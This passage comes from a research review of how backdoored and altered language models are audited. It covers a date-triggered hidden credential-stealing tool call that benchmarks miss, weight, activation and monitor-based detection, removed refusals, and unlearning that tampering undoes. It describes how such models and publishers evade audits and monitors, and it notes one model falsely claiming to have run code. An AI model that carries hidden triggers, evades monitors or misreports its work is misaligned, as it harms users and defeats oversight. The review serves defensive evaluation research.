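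Still, it would be hard to turn these gaps into a test. There is only one benign control of each size, so nobody knows how much two benign training runs would differ, and the backdoored models also trained on about twice as much data. The gaps also vary in direction. The backdoored models did better than the controls on XSTest, where one might have expected damage to show, and the smaller one did far better than its control on LiveCodeBench. A customer who downloads the model would also have no benign control to compare it with.

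Another agent backdoor, Back-Reveal, shows the same pattern. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, by less than 1%.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

Pallakonda and colleagues explain that benchmarks measure average behavior over ordinary use, while the backdoor changes behavior only when its trigger is present. The 3/N bound doesn't help because it covers only inputs like those tested. If no test has a 2026 date, a million clean results provide no evidence about a deployment where every request has one.

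Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a lower limit on the resulting error. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ the share of deployment inputs that do. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator runs m random tests on a model that is either safe or backdoored, then estimates how much harm it will do in deployment. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error in at least one of the two cases is no smaller than

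(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The second factor shrinks toward zero as tests accumulate if even a few test inputs contain the trigger, but if ε is zero, it stays at 1 however many tests the evaluator runs. When the trigger is a date that has arrived during deployment, δ is 1. With L close to 1, the error is then at least about 0.25, a quarter of the scale.

Scoring also helps explain the miss, because most of the 18 benchmarks check only an answer or a program, and an extra command would not affect the result. An evaluator who read every command would probably have caught most of the backdoored versions without knowing the trigger. Five of the six made the hidden call at least once in the 1,000 requests with an earlier date, and a model that makes it in 0.3% of requests has only a 5% chance of never making it in 1,000. These requests resembled the fine-tuning conversations, though, and the rate may be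 lower on other tasks.

A date is also much easier to guess than a random string of 20 tokens. An evaluator who set the date to 2026 and watched the tool calls would almost certainly have caught the backdoor on the first request. But Pallakonda and colleagues point out that the trigger could be anything the model can read from its context, such as a region, an account or a topic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds tool permissions and stored memories to the list, which a test environment may not reproduce.

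### What did catch it

Pallakonda and colleagues found three methods that worked. One audits the weights by measuring how far fine-tuning moved them from the original model. For each weight matrix they examined, they compared the share of weights below each possible value before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the largest difference (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). A result of 0.041 means that, at some value, the share of weights below it changed by 4.1 percentage points. They scored each model by the matrix that changed most. They also compared the models' internal activations on 500 prompts without the trigger.

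| Model | Weight change, benign | Weight change, backdoored | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps | Ratio for activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

The backdoored models changed more than the benign ones at both sizes. But the benign 8B model changed four times as much as the backdoored 4B model, so the amount of change is hard to interpret without a benign model of the same kind to compare it with.

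The margin is also smaller than it appears from the main ratios, because the backdoored models had trained for about twice as many steps as the controls. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model if its ratio is above 1.3 for weights or 1.15 for activations. After equal numbers of steps, the 8B model exceeds only the activation threshold and the 4B model exceeds only the weight threshold. The false-alarm rate is unknown, since the team derived both thresholds from these models, with one benign control of each size.

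To run the audit on a new upload, a model hub would have to train its own benign model with the publisher's recipe. The publisher may misstate the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how far the recipes can differ before the audit fails. In their experiment, they also trained the benign model on the publisher's harmless conversations, which a hub might not have. Other weight audits need only the checkpoint's declared parent.

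The second method needs no benign model. A language model picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, and raising the temperature setting makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models made the hidden call on 2.1–4.1% of requests with an earlier date. The benign controls never made it in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures. The test is easy to run for anyone with the weights, but the tester has to recognize the malicious call, and Pallakonda and colleagues searched for a string they already knew.

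The third method checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier grades the call, and if the grade is bad enough, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. This monitor caught all 3,181 hidden calls and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the hidden calls were the same command, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor recognizes that command in many conversations. When a smaller language model made the decision, it let two uploads through because the user happened to be asking about cloud credentials. Monitoring can protect users after a release, but it doesn't establish beforehand whether the model is safe to release.

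These results all come from two sizes of one model family, with one malicious command and one trigger. Detection may be harder in other settings. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), two guardrail models and a weight-based defense all failed to detect or prevent a different agent backdoor, which leaked confidential user information.

### Tests that adapt

Pallakonda and colleagues propose a new kind of evaluation that would vary the context, the available tools and the temperature, and test more intensively wherever the model's behavior begins to shift. It would assess the model's actions and also examine its reasoning. They leave open how to build it, but other researchers have tried parts of the idea.

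Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each of a model's outputs back to it as the next input. They tested six backdoored models with 20 everyday starting prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe. Within ten steps, the loop exposed backdoors in five of the models, but it never triggered the sixth. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The loop succeeded from 19% of starting points, so a tester needs to try several. The loop would probably not find SilentCall's trigger, because it changes the user's text but not the date.

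In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested a more flexible approach on 56 models with hidden behaviors, all trained not to confess them. An AI investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that wrote and ran many varied prompts. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped little with models that had learned from examples and received the stronger training against confessing. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, also show up in ordinary replies, which makes them easier to find than a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

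In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits, including automated ones, missed a narrow hidden loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it served.

In the worst case Srivastava considers, triggers are scattered among the possible inputs as if at random. A harmless answer to one query gives no clue about where to look next, so adapting queries to earlier answers doesn't help. Each query has the same probability ε of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator chooses it, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. Real triggers are usually more orderly, and a tester who works through a list of dates would find SilentCall's quickly. But a trigger may depend on several conditions at once, and three conditions with 50 possible values each give 125,000 combinations to try.

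It may be easier to guess what a backdoor does than what triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while letting only a small fraction of the weights change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should learn it faster than one that doesn't. They tested this on five models that misbehaved only when the system message indicated that nobody would review the responses. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from benign controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights could, without any mention of the trigger. For four of the five, the method worked even without a control, because the model learned its own hidden behavior much more readily than the other four models' behaviors.

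The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. An earlier, large-scale search had found this behavior, but it did not show up on Kane and colleagues' test prompts. When they let 5% of the adjustable weights change, the behavior reached 64% of the level it reached when all of them could change. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the search had not found in the model, stayed at zero.

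An evaluator looking for something like SilentCall would have to include credential theft, an obvious candidate, among the suspected behaviors. But none of these experiments involved a hidden tool call, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

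## Audits that compare a checkpoint with its declared parent

Many open-weight models are modified copies of a parent model, which the publisher usually names. If the parent's weights are also public, an auditor can subtract them from the copy's weights and see every change, including changes that no test would reveal. Pallakonda and colleagues used this kind of comparison to detect SilentCall, but they measured only how far the weights had moved, and the direction of the change can tell an auditor more.

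In the small example for AlphaEdit, the edit turned the row (2, −1, 0.5) into (2, −1, 3.5) without changing the outputs for the protected keys. Without running any inputs, an auditor can subtract the old row from the new one to get (0, 0, 3) and see that the edit affects only keys with a nonzero third entry and adds three times that entry to the output.

The difference is harder to interpret in a real model because ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the weights slightly. The auditor has to find the part of the difference that ordinary fine-tuning would not explain, which is easiest when someone has changed very few weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) examined a backdoored copy of Phi-2 (an open model with 2.8 billion weights) that differed from the original in about 0.0002% of its weights. The two models' top predictions agreed at every position on eight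 reference prompts, yet the weight comparison showed a large outlier.

Tanveer's scanner can also run without a parent checkpoint. In a test on 22 models, it labeled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It rated the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. These labels could help an investigator decide which models to examine first, but the scanner is no use as a deployment gate because it cleared none of the clean models.

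### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and identified the trigger without running the suspect model. The models answer questions about capital cities, which often include a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is Quito." They normally ignore a wrong suggestion, but if the question begins with a trigger phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with whatever the user suggested. Khilar also trained them on decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but leave the answer unchanged, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would often pick a decoy.

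The auditor needs the parent and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of it, which can be on an unrelated task. One fine-tune serves as the reference. For each matrix, let Δ be the suspect's weights minus the reference's, and let k be the key that a token produces there. To find k, the auditor runs the trusted parent on the token after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting keys. The suspect's output for k differs from the reference's by Δk. The token's score is the length of Δk, averaged over a small group of matrices in the same layer.

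High scores alone mean little, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task is. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also scores the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes to find the normal range for each token. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect, compared with a normal score of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 1, and "ledger" scores 5, compared with a normal score of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the higher raw score but is only 0.2 standard deviations above normal, while "ledger" is 6 above. On three models that Khilar scored both ways, this standardized score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

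The scan covers several early layers, takes each token's best result, and reports the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar fixed the scoring method and then tried it on new triggers in 14 models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the reported token was part of the trigger, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. For "Quartz ledger:" it was "ledger". (Khilar had used the GPT-2 triggers when choosing which layers to scan, so only the other eight models are a fully independent test.)

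An auditor who has the token can try to repair the model. Khilar's repair projects the token's direction out of the weights in the first six layers, so that those layers stop responding to it. Khilar compared this with other repairs on 17 backdoored models, counting a repair as successful if the attack then worked on fewer than 10% of triggered prompts, accuracy stayed within 5 points and perplexity stayed within 5%:

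| Repair | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | – |
| Remove the identified token's direction | 0.14 | 0.82 | 14 of 17 |
| Remove a random token's direction | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0 of 17 |
| Subtract a general tendency to agree with users | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0 of 17 |
| Fine-tune on clean data for one epoch | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0 of 17 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, the usual response to a suspected backdoor, had almost no effect. Removing a random token's direction had a larger effect than one might expect, so part of the drop to 0.14 may not be specific to the trigger. It also raised perplexity by 23%, compared with 1% for removing the identified token's direction, although removing a different random token's direction in a later experiment raised it by only 3.6%.

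The average of 0.14 comes from a few failures. Judging from the means and standard deviations for each trigger, the repair failed completely in two models and partly in a third. In both complete failures, the scan had chosen the wrong token. In the first it chose "capital", a word from the questions, and removing it seems to have eliminated nearly all of that model's correct answers. In the second it chose "phase", from a decoy, and removing it left accuracy at 0.88 and the backdoor fully working. The second failure is more worrying because an auditor who doesn't know the real trigger can't measure attack success and would see only that the model's accuracy was still good.

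The 17 models also come from the set that Khilar used to develop the method, so the repair results are weaker evidence than the 14 correct identifications. Even when the token is right, a simpler fix may be better. On six backdoors, deleting the token from prompts before they reached the model cut attack success to 0.05 on average, compared with 0.10 for the repair. The repair's main advantage is that it stays in the weights when someone passes the model on.

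The scan does not find the part of the model that produces the bad behavior. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still worked 97% of the time. The scan also ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor had disappeared during further training. The auditor therefore has to confirm a scan result by trying the phrase on the model.

It is uncertain how well the method would work on deployed models. All the models tested had half a billion weights or fewer, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the fine-tuning examples. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. The scan also ignores tokens made of digits, so it could not report SilentCall's trigger, the year 2026. An attacker who knows how the score is computed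 can defeat the scan by training the model to keep the score low, without weakening the backdoor.

### Checking for removed refusals

People often publish copies of open models, modified so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, sometimes within days of the original's release. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests an audit that a platform could run on such copies before distributing them. The audit combines one signal from the activations with one from the weights.

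The activation signal uses 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In the parent's middle layers, the average activations for the two kinds of prompt differ along a particular direction, which is closely tied to refusing. The auditor measures how far apart the two averages lie along that direction, first in the parent and then in the copy:

ρ = (gap in the copy) / (gap in the parent).

An intact model has a ρ near 1, and ρ falls toward 0 as someone removes the refusals.

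The weight signal measures how concentrated the change is. Any matrix of differences breaks down into perpendicular directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The signal is the strongest direction's share of the total,

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

averaged over matrices in the middle layers. Strengths of 9, 1 and 1 give 81/83, or 0.98, while three equal strengths give 0.33. The usual ways of removing refusals change the weights along very few directions, so they tend to give a high E₁.

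Hurtado puts both signals on a common scale and adds them. The test set contained 57 copies that had lost their refusals and 37 benign copies, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and a group of Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. In this table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered copy scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The other columns show what happened when Hurtado set the threshold on some families and applied it to another:

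| Signal | AUROC | Altered copies detected | Benign copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weights only | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

With a threshold set on the whole collection, the audit caught 53 of the 57 altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 benign ones. Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a manual review rather than a rejection, which seems right. If a platform received 10,000 uploads and 1% of them had lost their refusals, then at the rates in the table the audit would flag 90 of those 100 and about 1,090 benign ones, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

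Each signal makes up for a weakness in the other. Some removal methods spread the change over several directions, so the activation signal, which follows only one, can miss it. The weight signal still catches most of these changes, but it can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. A model that Hurtado retrained to refuse more had an E₁ of 1.0, the highest possible value. The benign copies included no models of this kind, so the true rate of false alarms may be higher.

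A platform could also just send the model some harmful requests. Hurtado used this method to decide which copies had lost their refusals, with another model judging the answers. The results therefore show that the internal signals agree well with a behavioral test, but they give no evidence that the signals detect anything the test would miss.

The audit also depends on the publisher naming the right parent. An honest mistake may do little harm. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 model with an earlier version of its parent, before instruction tuning, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection. A dishonest publisher, however, can name a parent that has already lost its refusals. The two checkpoints then look alike, and the audit missed both of the altered models that Hurtado tested this way. A signed record from the original developer would prevent this. Hurtado also suggests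 running the audit on the declared parent, but has not tested this. Even if the publisher names the right parent, they can train a model specifically to pass the audit, as Hurtado showed on one small model.

### Models that give way to a small internal push

The models in Hurtado's audit had openly stopped refusing. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026), Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues built models that still refuse but start complying when someone slightly changes their activations. They made one model from each of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and tested each one alongside its parent.

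Ordinary tests showed no consistent difference between the altered models and their parents. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as often and answered harmless questions about equally well. On 15 prompts designed to get around refusals, the altered Llama model complied with five and its parent with none, but the altered Gemma model did slightly better than its parent. A classifier applied to the models' activations as they responded also could not tell the altered models from their parents.

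The latent test perturbs the activations directly. For each harmful prompt, an optimizer looks for a vector that, when added to the activations at one middle layer, makes the model begin to agree. The vector can be at most 6% of the typical size of the activations. The model then writes a full response, and a judge model decides whether it is harmful. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with random vectors of the same size, which shows whether the model is weak in a particular direction or simply easy to disturb. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses:

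| Model | Direct requests, parent | Direct requests, altered | Optimized push, parent | Optimized push, altered | Random push, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 54 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 86 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13 | 5 | 48 | 82 | 7 |

The contrast is clear for Gemma and Llama. It is weaker for Qwen, whose parent already gave way on almost half the prompts.

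Jiang and colleagues also define a Latent Vulnerability Score, which measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of push. Let S be a harmlessness score that is higher for safer outputs, y the normal output, y′ the output under the push, and δ the added vector. For one prompt, the score is

max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

and a model's score is the median over prompts. At the targeted layer, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their parents, though for Qwen the difference could be due to chance. An openly harmful model scores near zero, because it has no safety left to lose, so the score is only useful alongside ordinary tests.

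Reading the activations differently might have exposed the altered models without any push. At the last token of a harmful prompt, their middle-layer activations nearly matched an openly harmful model's along the direction that separates that model from the parent. In later layers, the activations moved most of the way back toward the parent's before the model wrote its refusal. An auditor could make a harmful model for comparison by fine-tuning the parent. Jiang and colleagues did not subtract the parent's weights from the altered models' weights. Doing so would show that something had changed, but the change might look like ordinary fine-tuning.

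Whether this kind of fragility counts as hidden behavior depends on who can trigger it. A backdoor responds to something in the input, but this fragility appears when someone changes the model's activations, which users with only black-box access can't do directly. For them, the altered model behaves like its parent unless somebody finds text with the same effect. An automated search on the Llama models found such text for 13 of 25 harmful requests on the altered model, compared with 4 of 25 on its parent. In that case, ordinary input could trigger at least some of the fragility, and the five earlier failures on 15 prompts may have been a real warning.

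Anyone with the weights can apply the push or retrain the model. With harmful fine-tuning, the altered models reached 80% compliance within 5 steps, while their parents took 10 to 25. This difference would hardly matter to a determined attacker, because the parents resisted so little. It seems more accurate to treat fragility as a separate property, namely how small a change is enough to produce harmful behavior, than as a behavior the model already has.

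Nobody knows how common this fragility is in released models. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on four released models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, all trained to refuse harmful requests. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a weakness in a specific direction. It complied with 16 of 60 requests under a 6% push in that direction and 8 under a random push. The altered models therefore show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still be extremely fragile, but they don't show that normal training produces this fragility.

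### Where the undetectability theorems apply

These successes are consistent with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. The scan found backdoors that Khilar had planted using only the labels of poisoned training examples. Kaneko sorts the known cryptographic backdoors by how the secret enters the model, and none of them is planted this way. Several of the proofs also assume random layers that training leaves unchanged, which an ordinary fine-tuned language model does not have.

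Knowing the parent's weights does not always help an auditor find a hidden signal. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues still holds in this case, because subtracting the parent's weights leaves random noise that may or may not contain the signal. The auditor could still find the noise suspicious, since ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to leave plain noise in a few layers and no change anywhere else. A platform could refuse such a model until the publisher explained the noise, but it would then also turn away harmless models with added noise.

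Kaneko's defender still needs examples of the trigger to counter poisoned data. In one experiment, Kaneko got them from the backdoored model by using an existing search method and specifying which response to look for. Each trigger consisted of up to ten strings that had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. A scan like Khilar's might provide a starting point when the defender doesn't know the response, but nobody has tested this combination.

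How much assurance these audits give depends on whether the publisher is honest. If the publisher is honest and someone else has poisoned the training data, the attacker can't adjust the training to evade the audit, and both the theory and the experiments suggest that the auditor has the advantage. A dishonest publisher controls the training and can try to pass any audit whose method is public, though the audit may still catch publishers who don't try.

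## Unlearning dangerous knowledge while keeping benchmark scores

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model has to show that the removal worked. The usual evidence is that the model scores near chance on questions about the dangerous subject and almost the same as before on everything else. Many methods now achieve both, but with most of them a little further training brings the knowledge back.

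### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). An early version had 4,157 questions. They cover the precursors, neighbors and components of the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing that knowledge would itself be a risk. For example, research on making known viruses more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones. Each question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of the subject scores about 25%.

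Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to build a weapon. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help, but later experiments have undermined this inference.

They also introduced an unlearning method, which they later revised and renamed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It needs a forget set of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. Let h(x) be the activations at one middle layer when the model reads text x, and let h₀(x) be the original model's activations there. Before training starts, the developer picks a random direction u and a length c, then keeps both fixed. RMU changes the weights to minimize

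average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set,

where α sets how much the retain set counts. The left term pushes the activations for dangerous text toward the same meaningless vector, whatever the text is about. The right term holds the activations for ordinary text in place.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Beyond forgetting* as flooding the model with noise so that it can no longer access the knowledge. They also prove that a random direction is unlikely to have a meaning of its own, because in many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to any given direction. For activations with 4,096 entries, their bound puts the chance that the cosine between the two exceeds 0.1 in absolute value below three in a billion.

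The direction doesn't have to be random. Dang and colleagues used a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B, once with a random direction and once with one that represents positive sentiment. The two models scored 25.4% and 26.5% on WMDP, and 55.8% and 54.8% on MMLU. But the model with the random direction recognized 77.1% of negative film reviews as negative, while the other recognized 43.9%. A developer could introduce a bias like this by accident, or an attacker on purpose, and the two scores people usually report for unlearning would hardly change.

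### Keeping the change away from retained text

RMU penalizes changes in how the model processes ordinary text, but it can still make them if they help enough with forgetting. AlphaEdit replaced a similar penalty with a projection that confines the weight change to directions in which the protected keys have almost no component. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to unlearning.

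They run the retain set through the model and collect one key per example at each matrix they plan to change. They then find the main directions of these keys, up to 128 of them, and protect enough to cover 90% of the keys' squared length within that group. If the columns of U are the protected directions, the new output for a key k is

W′k = Wk + sBA(I − UUᵀ)k,

where s is a fixed scale. B and A are thin matrices whose product is the weight change, an approach called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. At the rank Ju and colleagues use, 64, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs about half a million trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. The factor I − UUᵀ removes the protected part of the key before the change acts on it.

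Ju and colleagues find their weight change through training, whereas AlphaEdit calculates its change with a formula. Before training, another language model writes a safe reply to each dangerous question. Training then makes this reply more likely and the original answer less likely, while a penalty preserves the answers to retained questions.

Their analysis of the protection is only first-order, meaning it adds up the direct effect of each changed matrix as if the others had stayed the same. As with AlphaEdit, changing one layer also alters the keys in later layers. Halving the update cuts these combined effects to about a quarter, so they are negligible for a tiny update, but the analysis doesn't limit how large they can be after hundreds of training steps.

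Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, prove when the protection becomes exact. They use projection to stop new deletions from disturbing earlier ones, but the argument applies to any protected text. If all of an example's keys at the first changed layer lie in the protected directions, that layer's output stays the same. The next layer then receives the same keys as before, and so on up to the model's answer. This works for updates of any size, provided that

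- the developer trains only projected matrices and freezes everything else,
- the projection applies to the final weight change, after the optimizer has rescaled it,
- every key of the example, at every layer, lies in the protected directions.

Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition holds only approximately in practice. A developer who protects 90% of the keys' squared length leaves the other 10% unprotected, and paraphrases of a protected text may have keys that the developer didn't collect.

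Ju and colleagues' experiments suggest that the projection does less to preserve the model's usefulness than its name implies. They tested versions of the method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns details about invented authors and then has to forget them. When they removed the projection, a measure of the model's remaining usefulness fell from 0.69 to 0.61. It fell to zero when they kept the projection but removed the ordinary retain penalty.

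Another version left out the training against the original answers. It matched the safe replies better than any other version, but scored 0.83 on a test of how much of the original answer can be extracted, compared with 0 for the full method. A model can therefore learn to give the right refusal and still retain the information.

On WMDP, the full method gave Zephyr-7B these scores, in percent:

| Subject removed | Version | WMDP | MMLU | Related MMLU subjects |
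|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | original | 63.6 | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| | unlearned | 27.3 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Cybersecurity | original | 44.7 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| | unlearned | 27.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |

These are good results by the usual standard. The comparison with RMU is less informative, because in Ju and colleagues' runs on Zephyr, RMU lowered MMLU to 23%, which is worse than guessing. Che and colleagues applied RMU to a Llama model and lost only 5 points on MMLU, so the Zephyr runs were probably badly tuned. Translating the questions into three languages or adding jailbreak instructions raised the unlearned model's WMDP scores to at most 29.5%. These checks change only the prompt, so they don't show what happens when someone trains the model further.

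### Dangerous questions and their benign neighbors

A projection can separate dangerous knowledge from benign knowledge only if the model represents them along different directions, and often it doesn't. For example, a question about patching a security flaw and one about exploiting it share most of their vocabulary, and a model's early layers represent them in much the same way.

Suppose the protected benign keys all lie along (1, 0), and a dangerous question has the key (0.96, 0.28). The projection allows changes only to the second weight. To move the output for the dangerous question by 1.4, that weight has to change by 1.4/0.28 = 5. The output for a benign question outside the protected sample, with the key (0.99, 0.1), then shifts by 0.5. If the dangerous key were (0, 1), the weight would have to change by only 1.4, and the benign output would shift by 0.14. A dangerous question that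 closely resembles benign ones therefore requires a larger weight change, which also causes larger shifts in the outputs for similar benign questions outside the sample.

Ronchetti (October 2026) tried to solve this in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* by choosing the protected sample more carefully. Instead of general text, Ronchetti used 2,076 benign questions, each the counterpart of a dangerous one. In the last quarter of the layers, 95% of the variation in the benign keys took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving 92% free. But as the small example shows, what matters is how much of a dangerous key lies in the free directions, and the number of free dimensions doesn't measure this.

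Ronchetti then trained four models to predict text about cyberattacks badly, with the changes confined to the free directions. The table gives percentages before and after:

| Model | Dangerous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
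| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen refused far more dangerous requests after the change but could still answer almost as many WMDP questions. Only Granite lost much of the knowledge, and it also lost 20 points on MMLU. Ronchetti found the same pattern with a second method, which subtracts the dangerous directions without any training. In every setting where the WMDP score fell substantially, MMLU fell too.

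Ronchetti concludes that the change mainly steers models toward refusing and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3's results support this reading. The model almost never refused anything beforehand, so there was no existing tendency for the change to strengthen, and its behavior stayed nearly the same.

All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the benign counterpart questions, but any reply that wasn't a refusal counted as an answer, whether or not it was correct. Granite scored 99.8% despite its losses on MMLU.

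Ronchetti also reports that the knowledge did not return during 100 steps of fine-tuning on text about cyberattacks, whereas a version without the projection regained half of what it had lost within 30 steps. This is weak evidence that the unlearning lasts, because Qwen's score had fallen by only about one point, or some 23 of 1,987 questions, which left very little to recover.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ju and colleagues, who brought the cybersecurity score close to chance while barely lowering the MMLU score. They used a different model, changed more layers and trained on specific replacement replies, and any of these could explain the difference. A score near chance also doesn't show that the facts are gone, because a model that has learned to redirect questions about a subject may answer multiple-choice questions on it at random.

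### Attacking the weights

*K-Bench* (2026) points out that unlearning by changing weights relies on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge remains. Che and colleagues tested that assumption by attacking 65 unlearned models in eleven ways. They used eight methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints for each method, and added one published model.

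Five of the attacks search for a prompt that brings the knowledge back. The other six tamper with the model itself. Two perturb its internal activations, one prunes weights, and three fine-tune it, including one that uses only ordinary Wikipedia text. Every attack had to find a single change that worked for all questions, so it could not force the right answer to each question separately.

To choose the best checkpoint for each method, Che and colleagues calculated a score:

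(fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25).

A score of 1 means that the model guesses on WMDP and has lost nothing else. For the method called RR in the table, WMDP accuracy fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, which gives 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. The WMDP and MMLU columns are percentages:

| Method | Unlearning score | MMLU | WMDP, no attack | WMDP, best prompt attack | WMDP, best tampering attack |
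|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RR | 0.96 | 61 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 59 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 63 | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 59 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 59 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.73 | 60 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 52 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 54 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Tampering brought back 40 of the 44 points that unlearning with RR had removed. An evaluator who ran only WMDP, MMLU and the five prompt attacks would have concluded that the biology knowledge was gone, because RR looks almost perfect in the first four columns of numbers.

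The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR, which trains a model to resist such attacks, withstood most of them, with one fine-tuning attack in nine raising its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR model could barely write fluently, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench compared with 0.78 for the original.

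Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful even if a model's weights will stay private, because a search for prompts can miss the most effective one. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. For 60 of them, that attack also did at least as well as secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Tampering can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve.

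The estimate can be very cautious, though. For RR, tampering gave 66% and the best prompt gave 28%. A developer who relied on tampering tests alone would reject models that are fairly safe behind an interface. All 65 models come from the same parent model, so the relationship may differ in models with other parents.

### Recovered or newly learned

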